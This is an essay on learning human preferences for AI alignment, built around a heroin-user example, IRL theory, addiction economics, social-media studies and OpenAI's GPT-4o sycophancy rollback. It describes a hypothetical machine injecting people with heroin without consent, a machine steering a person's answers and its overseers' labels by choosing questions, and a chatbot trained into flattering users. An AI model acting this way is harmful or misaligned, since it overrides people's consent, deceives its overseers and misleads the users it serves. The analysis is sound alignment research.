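A model that allows for irrationality has two parts, a reward function and a planner that turns it into choices. Here are three combinations that predict that the man will take heroin whenever someone offers it.

| Account | Heroin | Feast | What the planner does | Better option for his reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He seeks pleasure (R_P) | 9 | 6 | Picks the highest score | Heroin |
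| He gives in to craving (R_E) | 0.9 | 5.4 | Picks whatever he craves | Feast |
| He always picks the worst option (−R_P) | −9 | −6 | Picks the lowest score | Feast |

The last account is absurd, but it fits the man's behaviour exactly as well as the others. A friend who wanted to help him would give him heroin if the first account were true, but keep it from him if either of the other two were.

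Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises for any behaviour and any reward function, because there is always a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof is that the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. The man might care only about collecting stamps and have a planner that makes him take heroin regardless.

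Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching him for longer won't help identify his reward. A helper also has no safe way to act without knowing the reward. Regret is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever the helper does, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

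### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right account

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They then describe three combinations that are about as simple as any that fit:

- a planner that ignores rewards and does whatever the man does, with a reward of zero for everything;
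- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the man would do and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the man would do and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build each of these from a description of his behaviour. Any other combination that fits his behaviour must also contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter. But we learn nothing new about heroin or feasts from any of the three. The zero reward implies that nothing matters to him, and the reward of 1 implies that he always does exactly what he should.

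Simplicity also can't rule out the account in which he always picks the worst option. Adding two minus signs turns any planner and reward function into their opposites and hardly lengthens the program, so R_P with a rational planner is about as simple as −R_P with a perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that at least some of these simple but useless combinations still can't be ruled out if one also counts how long the program takes to run.

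They then argue that any reasonable account of a person is more complicated than these, because it has to state which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain such differences. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, so the right answer doesn't seem to follow from behaviour alone.

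This part of the argument is weaker, because the same reasoning could be used against physics. Scientists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could instead combine an empty starting universe with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics. A complicated account can also be the shortest way to generate someone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim only as a conjecture.

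The problem of the minus signs remains, and it is worse here than in physics, where two theories that predict the same events are equally good for prediction. Two accounts of a man can predict all the same behaviour, even though helpers who relied on one of them would do the opposite of what he wants.

### What extra assumptions do

People constantly judge each other's preferences, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people attribute preferences to others to find out what would satisfy them, as well as to predict what they will do.

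People disagree about how much one has to assume. Commenting on another of Armstrong's essays on this problem, a reader points out that he picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thinks this rules out any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher, and that a reasonable number of such examples would remove most of the dangerous candidates. Armstrong replies that a vast number of candidates would remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the reward function by hand.

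Choosing a sandwich over a stab wound rules out −R_P, if we assume that people don't usually do the worst thing available. It doesn't help us choose between R_P and R_E, because both rank the sandwich higher. To choose between them, we need assumptions about cases where people enjoy things they don't approve of, and people disagree about those cases.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried making more specific assumptions about error. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model that treats all mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person simply prefers smoking. Their own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away is worth only

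1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would also choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Someone else with the same tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The researchers also gave a model that allows for this kind of inconsistency three outings by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model that doesn't allow for such inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar walks, most favoured explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

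If a heroin user takes a long detour to avoid his dealer's street, that is some evidence that he would rather not take the drug, but it isn't necessarily evidence for R_E. Suppose a dose gives him 9 units of pleasure on the day he takes it and 15 units of misery the next day, and that k = 1. The day before he is offered the dose, it seems worth 9/2 − 15/3 = −0.5, so he plans to refuse. When he is offered it, it seems worth 9 − 15/2 = 1.5, so he takes it. Impatience about pleasure and pain can explain why he breaks his resolution, even if he doesn't judge the pleasure to be fake.

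We could therefore add a fourth account to the table, in which the man has R_P and an impatient planner. This account also implies that he would be better off without ordinary heroin, because the dose and its aftermath add up to −6. Unlike the account based on R_E, it implies that a harmless version would be better for him than the feast.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that only exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, never produces such preference reversals. With other kinds of discounting, a modeller must also make an assumption about how people plan around their own future changes of mind. If that assumption is wrong, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be the person's own, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification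 and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes.

How much a wrong model of a person distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that one can construct tiny biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward very wrong. But they identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If those conditions hold, a better theory of craving would improve our estimate of what heroin users want.

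The method also affects what reward one finds. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recovers the preferences that people's choices reveal, while methods that try to remove biases aim at the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Neither set of preferences is the same as R_P or R_E. A well-informed person who cared only about pleasure could prefer heroin if it did no harm.

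### Looking inside the person

Sotala doubts that utility functions can define human values, partly because of addiction. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. A function that records only which option he picks leaves out the second desire. It also doesn't show whether he enjoys the drug, since people can want things they don't like. Sotala suggests that behaviour people both like and want should count for more than behaviour they only want.

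He therefore looks for values in the mind instead of in choices. He proposes that people's values are concepts that group situations where they have been rewarded, and that the pleasant or unpleasant feelings attached to these concepts partly represent the concepts' value. He focuses on liking because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. Focusing on liking would bring his account closer to R_P than to R_E, since an addict who enjoys heroin and disapproves of it still likes it.

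Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at a person's internal reasoning. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. She calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she must think her hand is better than his, perhaps because she has worked out the odds from the cards, but if she wants Bob to win, she must think his hand is better, perhaps because he is acting so confidently.

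Alice's decision is the same either way, but the steps that led to it differ. If she were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no labels. To apply the method to a heroin user, we would need to know which brain activity represents pleasure and which represents approval, and even the best available brain signature of pleasure hasn't been tested on a drug high.

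### A machine that learns too much about heroin

In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, a machine leaves people alone while it knows little about them, but injects them with heroin once it has learned how they react. It does this because it makes a false assumption about their rationality.

The machine considers five simple reward functions, which range from a strong preference for heroin to a strong preference for avoiding it, and twenty compound ones, in which the person's attitude depends on whether the machine has injected them. It starts with a probability of 0.45 that the person mildly prefers to avoid heroin and 0.45 that they strongly prefer to avoid it. An injection scores −1 under the mild preference and −2 under the strong one, while doing nothing scores +1 and +2 respectively. Together, these two possibilities contribute −1.35 to the expected score of an injection and +1.35 to that of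 doing nothing. The other possibilities are too unlikely to change the result, so the machine does nothing.

The machine then learns that people desperately seek heroin after an injection and mildly avoid it otherwise. None of the simple functions predicts both behaviours, and only one compound function makes them rational. That function scores an injection at 2 and leaving the person alone at 1, so the machine injects people.

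The machine would have done better to treat the injection as overriding what the person wants, and to learn only from how people behave without it. But it couldn't have learned to do this by watching people.

Giving someone a single sock has the same structure as the heroin example. They will probably look for another, though they weren't looking for socks before. Nobody would say the gift had overridden their preferences. We treat the cases differently because of what we already believe about socks and heroin.

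A reader objects that the machine's conclusion doesn't follow. The person never decides whether the machine injects them, so their behaviour can't show how good life after an injection is compared with life without one. If we subtracted 1,000 from every score that applies after an injection, the function would still predict that the person seeks heroin as desperately as before. But an injection would then score 2 − 1,000 = −998, and the machine would leave the person alone. Which version of the function the machine adopts depends on what it believed at the start.

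Armstrong accepts that adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the predicted behaviour. He replies that comparing any two utility functions requires a way to put them on a common scale, and that the same method might also work for the two halves of a compound function. He had originally imagined the machine judging the size of a reward by how hard the person works for it, so desperate seeking would be evidence of a high score. But when the reader asks why desperate seeking isn't evidence that going without heroin is very bad, he concedes the point.

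The reader suggests looking at whether the person tries to bring about or prevent the injection. If they do neither, the machine should treat the two situations as equally good and so have no reason to change anything. This seems sensible. In real life most people would fight off someone who tried to inject them, and the model leaves out this kind of evidence. But the suggestion works less well for gradual influences that people don't notice and so don't resist.

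The objection shows that the machine needn't inject anyone, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe, because the machine's decision depends on a constant that no behaviour can reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further danger. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that an injection would override the person's real preferences, under which being injected scores −2. It assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the craving reflects a real preference, under which the injection scores 1,000. Leaving the person alone scores 1 either way. The expected score of the injection is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × (−2) = 8.02, which is higher than 1, so the machine injects the person.

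Asking the person afterwards may not help either. Armstrong imagines the machine offering heroin to anyone who says that their true reward function is whatever the machine proposes. A dependent user would presumably say so. If R_E relied on such answers, the machine could cause both the craving and the endorsement.

### When two rewards stop agreeing

The machine has to deal with new cases as well as explain behaviour it has already seen. Reward splintering happens when several rewards fit the known cases but differ on new ones. A machine that had only seen people eat, walk and listen to music might fit their behaviour equally well with R_P and R_E, and not learn that the two differ until someone mentions heroin.

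Sotala describes a similar problem in law. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land. This caused no difficulty until the aeroplane was invented and landowners could in principle treat every flight over their land as trespass. Congress made the airways public, which did landowners little harm and made air travel practical. A record of people's old preferences about land couldn't have supported that decision unless it included the reasons for them.

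One can measure how far several rewards have splintered:

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

Here f(r) is the weight given to reward r, and m is the highest expected score any available option achieves. The first part is the average of the best scores under each reward. The second part is the best score that a single option achieves under the averaged reward. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if one option is best under all the rewards.

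In this example, R_P and R_E each have a weight of one half. The best score under R_P is 9, from heroin, and the best under R_E is 5.4, from the feast, so the first part is (9 + 5.4)/2 = 7.2. Averaging the rewards gives heroin (9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95 and the feast (6 + 5.4)/2 = 5.7, so the second part is 5.7. The difference is 7.2 − 5.7 = 1.5.

If a walk that scores 3 on R_P and 2.7 on R_E replaces the heroin, the feast is best under both rewards, so each part comes to 5.7 and the difference is 0. The rewards still give different numbers, but this no longer affects what anyone should do.

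The figure of 1.5 is also the most units of reward it would be worth giving up to find out which reward function is correct. If the machine serves the feast, it loses 9 − 6 = 3 units if R_P is right and nothing if R_E is right, for an average loss of 1.5. When the alternative is a walk, it would not be worth giving up any reward to find out.

The measure depends heavily on the weights. Heroin comes first whenever the weight on R_P is above 0.6. One proposal sets the weights by how well each reward fits the known cases and how simple it is:

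f(r) = exp(−d − c)

where d is the distance from the known cases and c is complexity. Suppose both rewards fit perfectly, and R_P has a complexity of 1 and R_E, which needs an endorsement for every pleasure, has a complexity of 2. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, R_P gets about 0.73. Heroin then scores about 6.8 and the feast about 5.8, so the machine would hand out heroin because R_P is easier to write down.

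The average also depends on the scale of each reward. Multiplying every R_P score by 10 doesn't change how R_P ranks anything, but with equal weights it raises the average to 45.45 for heroin and only 32.7 for the feast. A modeller has to decide how many units of one reward are worth a unit of the other before using the measure.

### Caution and asking

If it is unclear which reward is right, a machine could be cautious and judge each option by its lowest score. Heroin's lowest score is 0.9 and the feast's is 5.4, so the machine would choose the feast. But under the multiplying rule, R_E is never higher than R_P for a pleasure, because endorsement can't exceed 1. The lowest score is therefore always the one from R_E, and the machine makes the same choices as it would using R_E alone.

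The cautious machine would also share R_E's faults. Its caution protects people from pleasures they may regret, but it can also deprive them of harmless ones that other people dislike. For the two men in Bentham's London, R_P scored their night together at 8 and R_E at 0.4. If a quiet evening apart gave each of them 2 units of pleasure, endorsed at 0.9, that evening's lowest score would be 1.8, compared with 0.4 for the night together. The machine would keep them apart because their neighbours disapproved.

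The machine could instead ask the man what he wants. Van Roy, in *Reward Learning* (2025), uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Midas would have done better if the genie had asked whether he was sure and whether he meant food as well. The most useful questions are about cases where the likely rewards conflict, so the machine should ask the man about a harmless dose of heroin rather than whether he prefers a feast to a walk.

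More information can also make the two rewards agree again. If the man says he would fully endorse the pleasure of a harmless dose, R_E will rank that dose above the feast, as R_P does.

But the answer can depend on the question. In the surveys about happiness, people answered differently about the same character depending on whether they were asked if she felt good or if she was happy. Asking the man whether heroin feels good is likely to produce support for R_P, while asking whether the pleasure is worth having may produce support for R_E. A machine that can predict both answers can therefore choose which reward function his answer will support by choosing which question to ask.

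People could label some questions as manipulative and train the machine to avoid them. This might work for a while, but a capable enough machine could also predict which questions they would label that way and influence the labels too. The machine would then learn nothing from further questions, because it could have arranged the answers. It would be safer to decide in advance which question the man should answer, and to ask him when he is neither high nor in withdrawal.

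### Mistaking a means for an end

Even an honest and rational person's choices can mislead a machine about reward. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer their taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

A method that confuses reward with expected value will count all the good that Alice expects to come from the vegetables as part of their reward. Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In their example, an agent moves between an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. The agent usually has to wait a long time in the ordinary state before it reaches the stepping stone. From there it can stay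 where it is or move on to the goal, which sends it back to the start.

Suppose M is 100 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is 1% at each step. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the machine has learned the wrong reward for the stepping stone, and scores it at 5 because it leads somewhere good. By this measure, staying there earns 5 per step and moving on earns about 1.03, so the machine stays forever. Its true average is −1 per step, the worst possible.

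They also show how a machine could make this mistake. Suppose people compare single moves from one state to another and consider where each move leads, while the machine assumes they judge only immediate reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the reward it learns will equal the expected value plus a constant. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on human preferences climbed a ladder on the way to a key but stayed at the top.

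A more realistic example is a machine that learns to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder from choices between transcripts produced by professional therapists. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, and later for longer. A machine that learned to pursue these short successes as its goal might keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming.

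The damage is this severe only when the real goal is hard to reach often and the stepping stone is easy to stay at but much less rewarding than average. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but expect the problem to arise more widely. Van Roy describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people judge a sequence of events by the rewards along the way plus the expected value of where it ends, and to learn both from their choices.

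The same confusion can make R_P look like R_E. If a man who loves heroin refuses it only because of its consequences, the machine may give the experience itself a low score and wrongly predict that he would refuse a harmless dose. Conversely, if a dependent user takes heroin to avoid withdrawal, the machine may infer pleasure that he doesn't feel.

A better test would be to offer the man a choice between a harmless dose of heroin and a feast, some days in advance, when he feels no craving. If he chooses the feast, he may not endorse the pleasure of heroin, or he may enjoy food more. His choice alone doesn't show which, but his ratings of the two experiences could. If he rates heroin at 9 and the feast at 6 and still chooses the feast, R_E fits him better than R_P, unless he wants something from the feast besides pleasure, such as the company.

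## Measuring welfare when people do not endorse what they enjoy

Governments and companies can rarely compare people's choices with their ratings of the options. Usually they know only what people bought, clicked on or came back to. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin explain that economists have traditionally inferred well-being from such records by assuming that people are fully rational and that their choices therefore show what is good for them. This assumption implies that every dose of heroin someone buys makes them better off.

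### The same dose in two economic models

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, defend the assumption even for heroin. They treat past use as a stock, S, which grows with each dose and wears off over time. In the simplest version,

dS/dt = c − δS

where c is the current rate of use and δ is the rate at which the effects of past use fade. For a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers the user's well-being and may lower their earnings. It can also raise the benefit of one more dose. If that benefit rises by more than the future cost does, using more today leads to using more later, which is how Becker and Murphy define addiction.

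Their addict foresees all of this. He takes a dose if its pleasure is worth more to him than its "full price", which is the money he pays plus the value he puts on the later harm. He may still be unhappy. Becker and Murphy accept that divorce, unemployment or a death often starts an addiction, but they think an addict would be even unhappier if someone kept him from the drug. They also compare heavy drinkers who say they want to stop but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. On their view, the drinkers will stop and the single people will marry once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term costs.

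*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts instead from the premise that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. In its model, a person is always in either a "cold" mode, in which he chooses what he most prefers, or a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug regardless of his preferences. Past use and cues such as a needle make the hot mode more likely. Bernheim and Rangel compare drug use in the hot mode to the mistake of American visitors in London who look left and step in front of traffic coming from the right, which does not show that they prefer to be hit. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) presents the model without its mathematics.

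Suppose a dose costs $50 and gives 9 units of pleasure, each worth $10 to the user (invented numbers, as before). If he is Becker and Murphy's addict, his purchase shows that he values the later harm at less than $40, say $30. If a cue triggered the purchase, it doesn't show how he values the harm, and when calm he might put it at $100. The table also includes R_E, with the pleasure endorsed at 0.1.

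| How the modeller values the dose | Pleasure | Price | Later harm | Ordinary dose | Free dose with no later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | $90 | $50 | $30 | +$10 | +$90 |
| Bernheim and Rangel, if a cue triggered it | $90 | $50 | $100 | −$60 | +$90 |
| R_E, with the same $100 of harm | $9 | $50 | $100 | −$141 | +$9 |

If the police arrest the dealer and the man goes without, this is a loss of $10 in the first row and a gain of $60 in the second. But the two economic models give the same result for the free, harmless dose. Bernheim and Rangel's user cares about pleasure and discounts the future at a fixed rate, so his reward function is close to R_P, but his planner sometimes fails. Their model is therefore a reason to distrust his purchases, but not to think that the pleasure of heroin is worth less than other pleasure.

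A modeller who accepts the second model also has to know how many doses are mistakes. If the man plans some doses for free weekends, when he values the harm at only $30, each is worth $10 to him. One triggered dose on a working day cancels out six of these. Bernheim and Rangel simulated a user of a heroin-like drug week by week over 40 years. At low levels of addiction, the user goes where the drug is. As his addiction grows, he avoids such places and then enters rehabilitation, but if he becomes very highly addicted, he mostly gives up resisting. Many of the doses he takes at that stage aren't mistakes in the model's sense, because he prefers using to his remaining alternatives, although earlier mistakes helped bring him to that point.

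Purchases alone don't show whether a choice was a mistake or a preference, so Bernheim and Rangel suggest comparing people's intentions with their later actions. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Becker and Murphy could reply that the rest were still looking for an easy enough way to quit. That reply is less convincing for the behaviour described in Bernheim and Rangel's earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (2002). Some addicts call a dose a mistake while they are taking it. Some drinkers take disulfiram, which causes a highly unpleasant reaction to alcohol. Others enter a clinic because they expect cravings and want to be unable to act on them, whereas a consistently rational addict should prefer a clinic that supplied the drug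 on request.

The choice of model matters a good deal for policy. As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Becker and Murphy's model implies that a government should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to other people. Under Bernheim and Rangel's model, the government also has a reason to protect users from their own mistakes, but a tax may be a bad way to do so. Triggered use responds less to price than planned use, so a tax mainly discourages the doses people wanted, while people who are already addicted keep paying.

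### Phone use that people would rather limit

Researchers can run experiments on phone use that they couldn't run on heroin use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their screen time with an app. It focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

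One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments ended, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for the first three weeks and 12 minutes less for the next three. The lasting reduction is evidence of habit, which Becker and Murphy's model also predicts.

A second treatment tested self-control. Participants could set daily limits for each app, starting the next day, and most couldn't immediately override them. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and 78% were still using binding ones in the final weeks. Participants' use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People with no self-control problem have no reason to pay for limits, since they can cut their use without them.

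Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31%, if they had no self-control problems. This reduction is larger than the one the limits achieved because, in the model, using the apps less now also weakens the habit later.

If the unwanted minutes were making people miserable, R_P and R_E would both count them as a loss, but the evidence for misery is weak. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, reports that the payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of this gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both treatments clearly reduced the behaviour people complained of, such as using the phone for longer than they intended,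 so people came closer to the use they endorsed without becoming measurably happier, at least over a few weeks.

The brief also estimates the loss in money. Under simplifying assumptions, lack of self-control costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Three weeks at 48 minutes a day comes to nearly 17 hours, so an hour of unwanted use costs its user about 27 cents. The loss is this small because the model counts the benefit people get from the extra time and subtracts only the amount by which they would rather have done something else. A threshold version of R_E, which assigns no value to a disapproved pleasure, would produce a much larger figure from the same behaviour. Allcott and colleagues also stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit from it. They cite estimates that single platforms are worth between $50 billion and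 over $300 billion a year to American users.

These participants chose to join a study advertised on social media, and the researchers helped them set limits that matched their stated ideal. Fewer people would probably have set limits without that help. The experiment also took place before short videos became so common on these platforms.

### Posts that hold attention and posts that people want

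The phone experiment measured time, but the same hour can contain posts a person is glad to have read and posts they wish they hadn't. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared individual posts in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting user actions such as replying, sharing and lingering. The users then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

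Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). In Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. A welfare measure based on time would therefore have counted the political tweets as an improvement.

It is harder to say how R_P would score the algorithm's tweets. They made readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and also a little sadder, more anxious and happier. Anger isn't always unpleasant, since some people enjoy being indignant about their opponents. To calculate R_P, the researchers would also have had to ask how pleasant each tweet was to read.

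Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It left users happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's list did. Pleasure and endorsement therefore seem to favour the same posts here, and engagement seems to be a poor guide to both. But while the third list contained less hostility towards the user's own political side than the algorithm's list, it contained about as much towards the other side. People apparently approve of some hostile posts on reflection, so asking them what they want won't remove everything that critics of social media dislike. The lists drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

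### Training on immediate ratings

Unlike a social media algorithm, which chooses among existing posts, a chatbot writes its own text, and its developer can train it to write whatever gets good ratings. During this training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. Over many rounds, even a slight scoring advantage for flattery can make the model much more flattering.

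In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

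For example, suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 6 from users, while a flattering answer scores 5 on the main signal and 9 from users. The honest answer wins by 6.7 to 6.2 if users' ratings make up 30% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5 if they make up 50%. The order changes at 40%, so a developer could raise the weight several times without seeing any problem and then see a large one.

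Testing didn't prevent the release, because the tests relied partly on the same kind of rating. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces a comment by Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

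A thumbs-up is already a favourable judgement, so a system that pursues it is not simply pursuing R_P instead of R_E. Someone who clicks it after hearing that their business plan is brilliant feels good and also approves of the answer. But they rate the answer without much time or information, and might withdraw their approval after showing the plan to a bank. R_E based on the user's verdict at the moment of rating would therefore have gone wrong in much the same way as R_P.

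The obvious remedy is to ask people for their judgement later. The six improvements OpenAI listed in its May account did not include asking users to rate old answers again, though it did promise to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' judgement. Research on social media has gone a little further. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared feeds ordered by predicted engagement, by date, and by a rule that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. The researchers asked participants about their experience of the platform every week for two months. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A weekly answer covers many posts, so it can show which feed people prefer but not which post to show next.

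Milli and colleagues mention two methods that could guide individual choices. One learns from clicks and viewing time only to the extent that they predict what users say they want. The other, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024, measures whether users come back to the platform, on the theory that people return to things of lasting value. That may be reasonable for a newspaper, but people also return to heroin, so for an addictive product the second method could reward the behaviour it is meant to correct.

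### Comparing the instruments

The studies use four main ways of finding out how people are doing, apart from watching their behaviour.

| Instrument | Typical question | Closest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary report | How pleasant do you feel right now? | R_P |
| Later satisfaction | Looking back, how satisfied are you with the evening? | A mixture of the two |
| Stated endorsement | Was that pleasure worth having, apart from its effects? | R_E, judged by the person |
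| Payment to restrict oneself | What would you pay to be unable to do it next week? | Neither |

Momentary reports come closest to measuring R_P because a researcher can add them up over an evening. Allcott and colleagues texted participants three questions a week, which is often enough to detect a change in habits but would usually miss a two-minute rush. Asking more often interrupts the experience, and someone on a strong dose of a drug may not answer at all. If the people who feel the most pleasure are the least likely to reply, the average will be too low.

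Asking people later how satisfied they were avoids interrupting the experience, but what happens afterwards can affect their ratings. Someone who rates an evening on heroin 2 out of 10 the next day may have enjoyed it but now feel ill, may have forgotten how good it felt, or may disapprove of it. Luck can also affect ratings. If a chatbot gives sound advice about a business and the business fails anyway, its owner may rate the advice badly a year later.

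A question about endorsement can exclude the aftermath if people can set it aside. Its main weakness is that people want to look respectable. Bernheim and Rangel note that pornography accounts for a large share of internet use, although few people publicly admit to enjoying it. A survey could therefore show low endorsement of a pleasure that most respondents privately think is fine. Confidentiality can reduce embarrassment in front of others, but not shame that people have internalized.

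Payment is useful because lying costs money. But it measures the gap between what someone plans to do and what they expect to do, which either reward can produce. When calm, the impatient man with R_P, whose dose brings 9 units of pleasure and then 15 of misery, would pay up to the equivalent of 6 units to have the dose put out of reach. If he had R_E instead and endorsed the pleasure at 0.1, he would pay up to 14.1. Either man might buy a place in a clinic, and a researcher who saw only the purchase couldn't tell which reward he had.

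Suppose the heroin is harmless, and each man expects to take it if it is available and have the feast if it isn't. Without the heroin, the first man would lose 9 − 6 = 3 units, so he would pay nothing to have it locked away. The second man would gain 5.4 − 0.9 = 4.5 units, so he would pay up to that much. Real heroin is harmful, however, and social media also has after-effects, such as lost sleep.

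Willingness to pay for a lock also misses people who don't foresee their own weakness. Someone who is sure he will stop after one dose sees no need for a lock. Participants in the phone experiment repeatedly underestimated their future use, though only by about 6 minutes a day. A poor user may badly want a lock but be unable to afford it, so comparing people by what they would pay gives more weight to the rich.

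A modeller who has to choose would do best to measure pleasure with momentary reports and endorsement with a separate question asked on a calm day. Keeping the answers apart lets other people combine them by a different rule. Later satisfaction and payment mix several things that are hard to separate afterwards.

### Norms for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against making a person's reward the target. It criticises the preferentist approach, which represents people's values as preferences, treats rational action as maximising preference satisfaction, and aims for machines that satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. The paper objects that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with time and context, and that some values may have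 no common scale. It considers learning a reward function suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that a machine should follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, much as a good accountant follows the standards of accounting rather than doing whatever pleases the client.

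On this view, a machine can decide how to handle heroin without knowing whether a person's pleasure in it is genuine. Comparing the feast with an injection would be outside the role of a machine that plans dinners, whatever the man's scores. A machine that manages a hospital's drugs would release diamorphine to a surgical patient with a prescription and refuse it to a visitor who wants to get high, even if both would feel the same 9 units of warmth. One that works for a drug service might tell a user honestly about doses and overdoses and help him find treatment if he asks. The machine in Armstrong's heroin model would act wrongly as soon as it injected someone without consent, and we would not need to work out what the person's craving meant to judge that.

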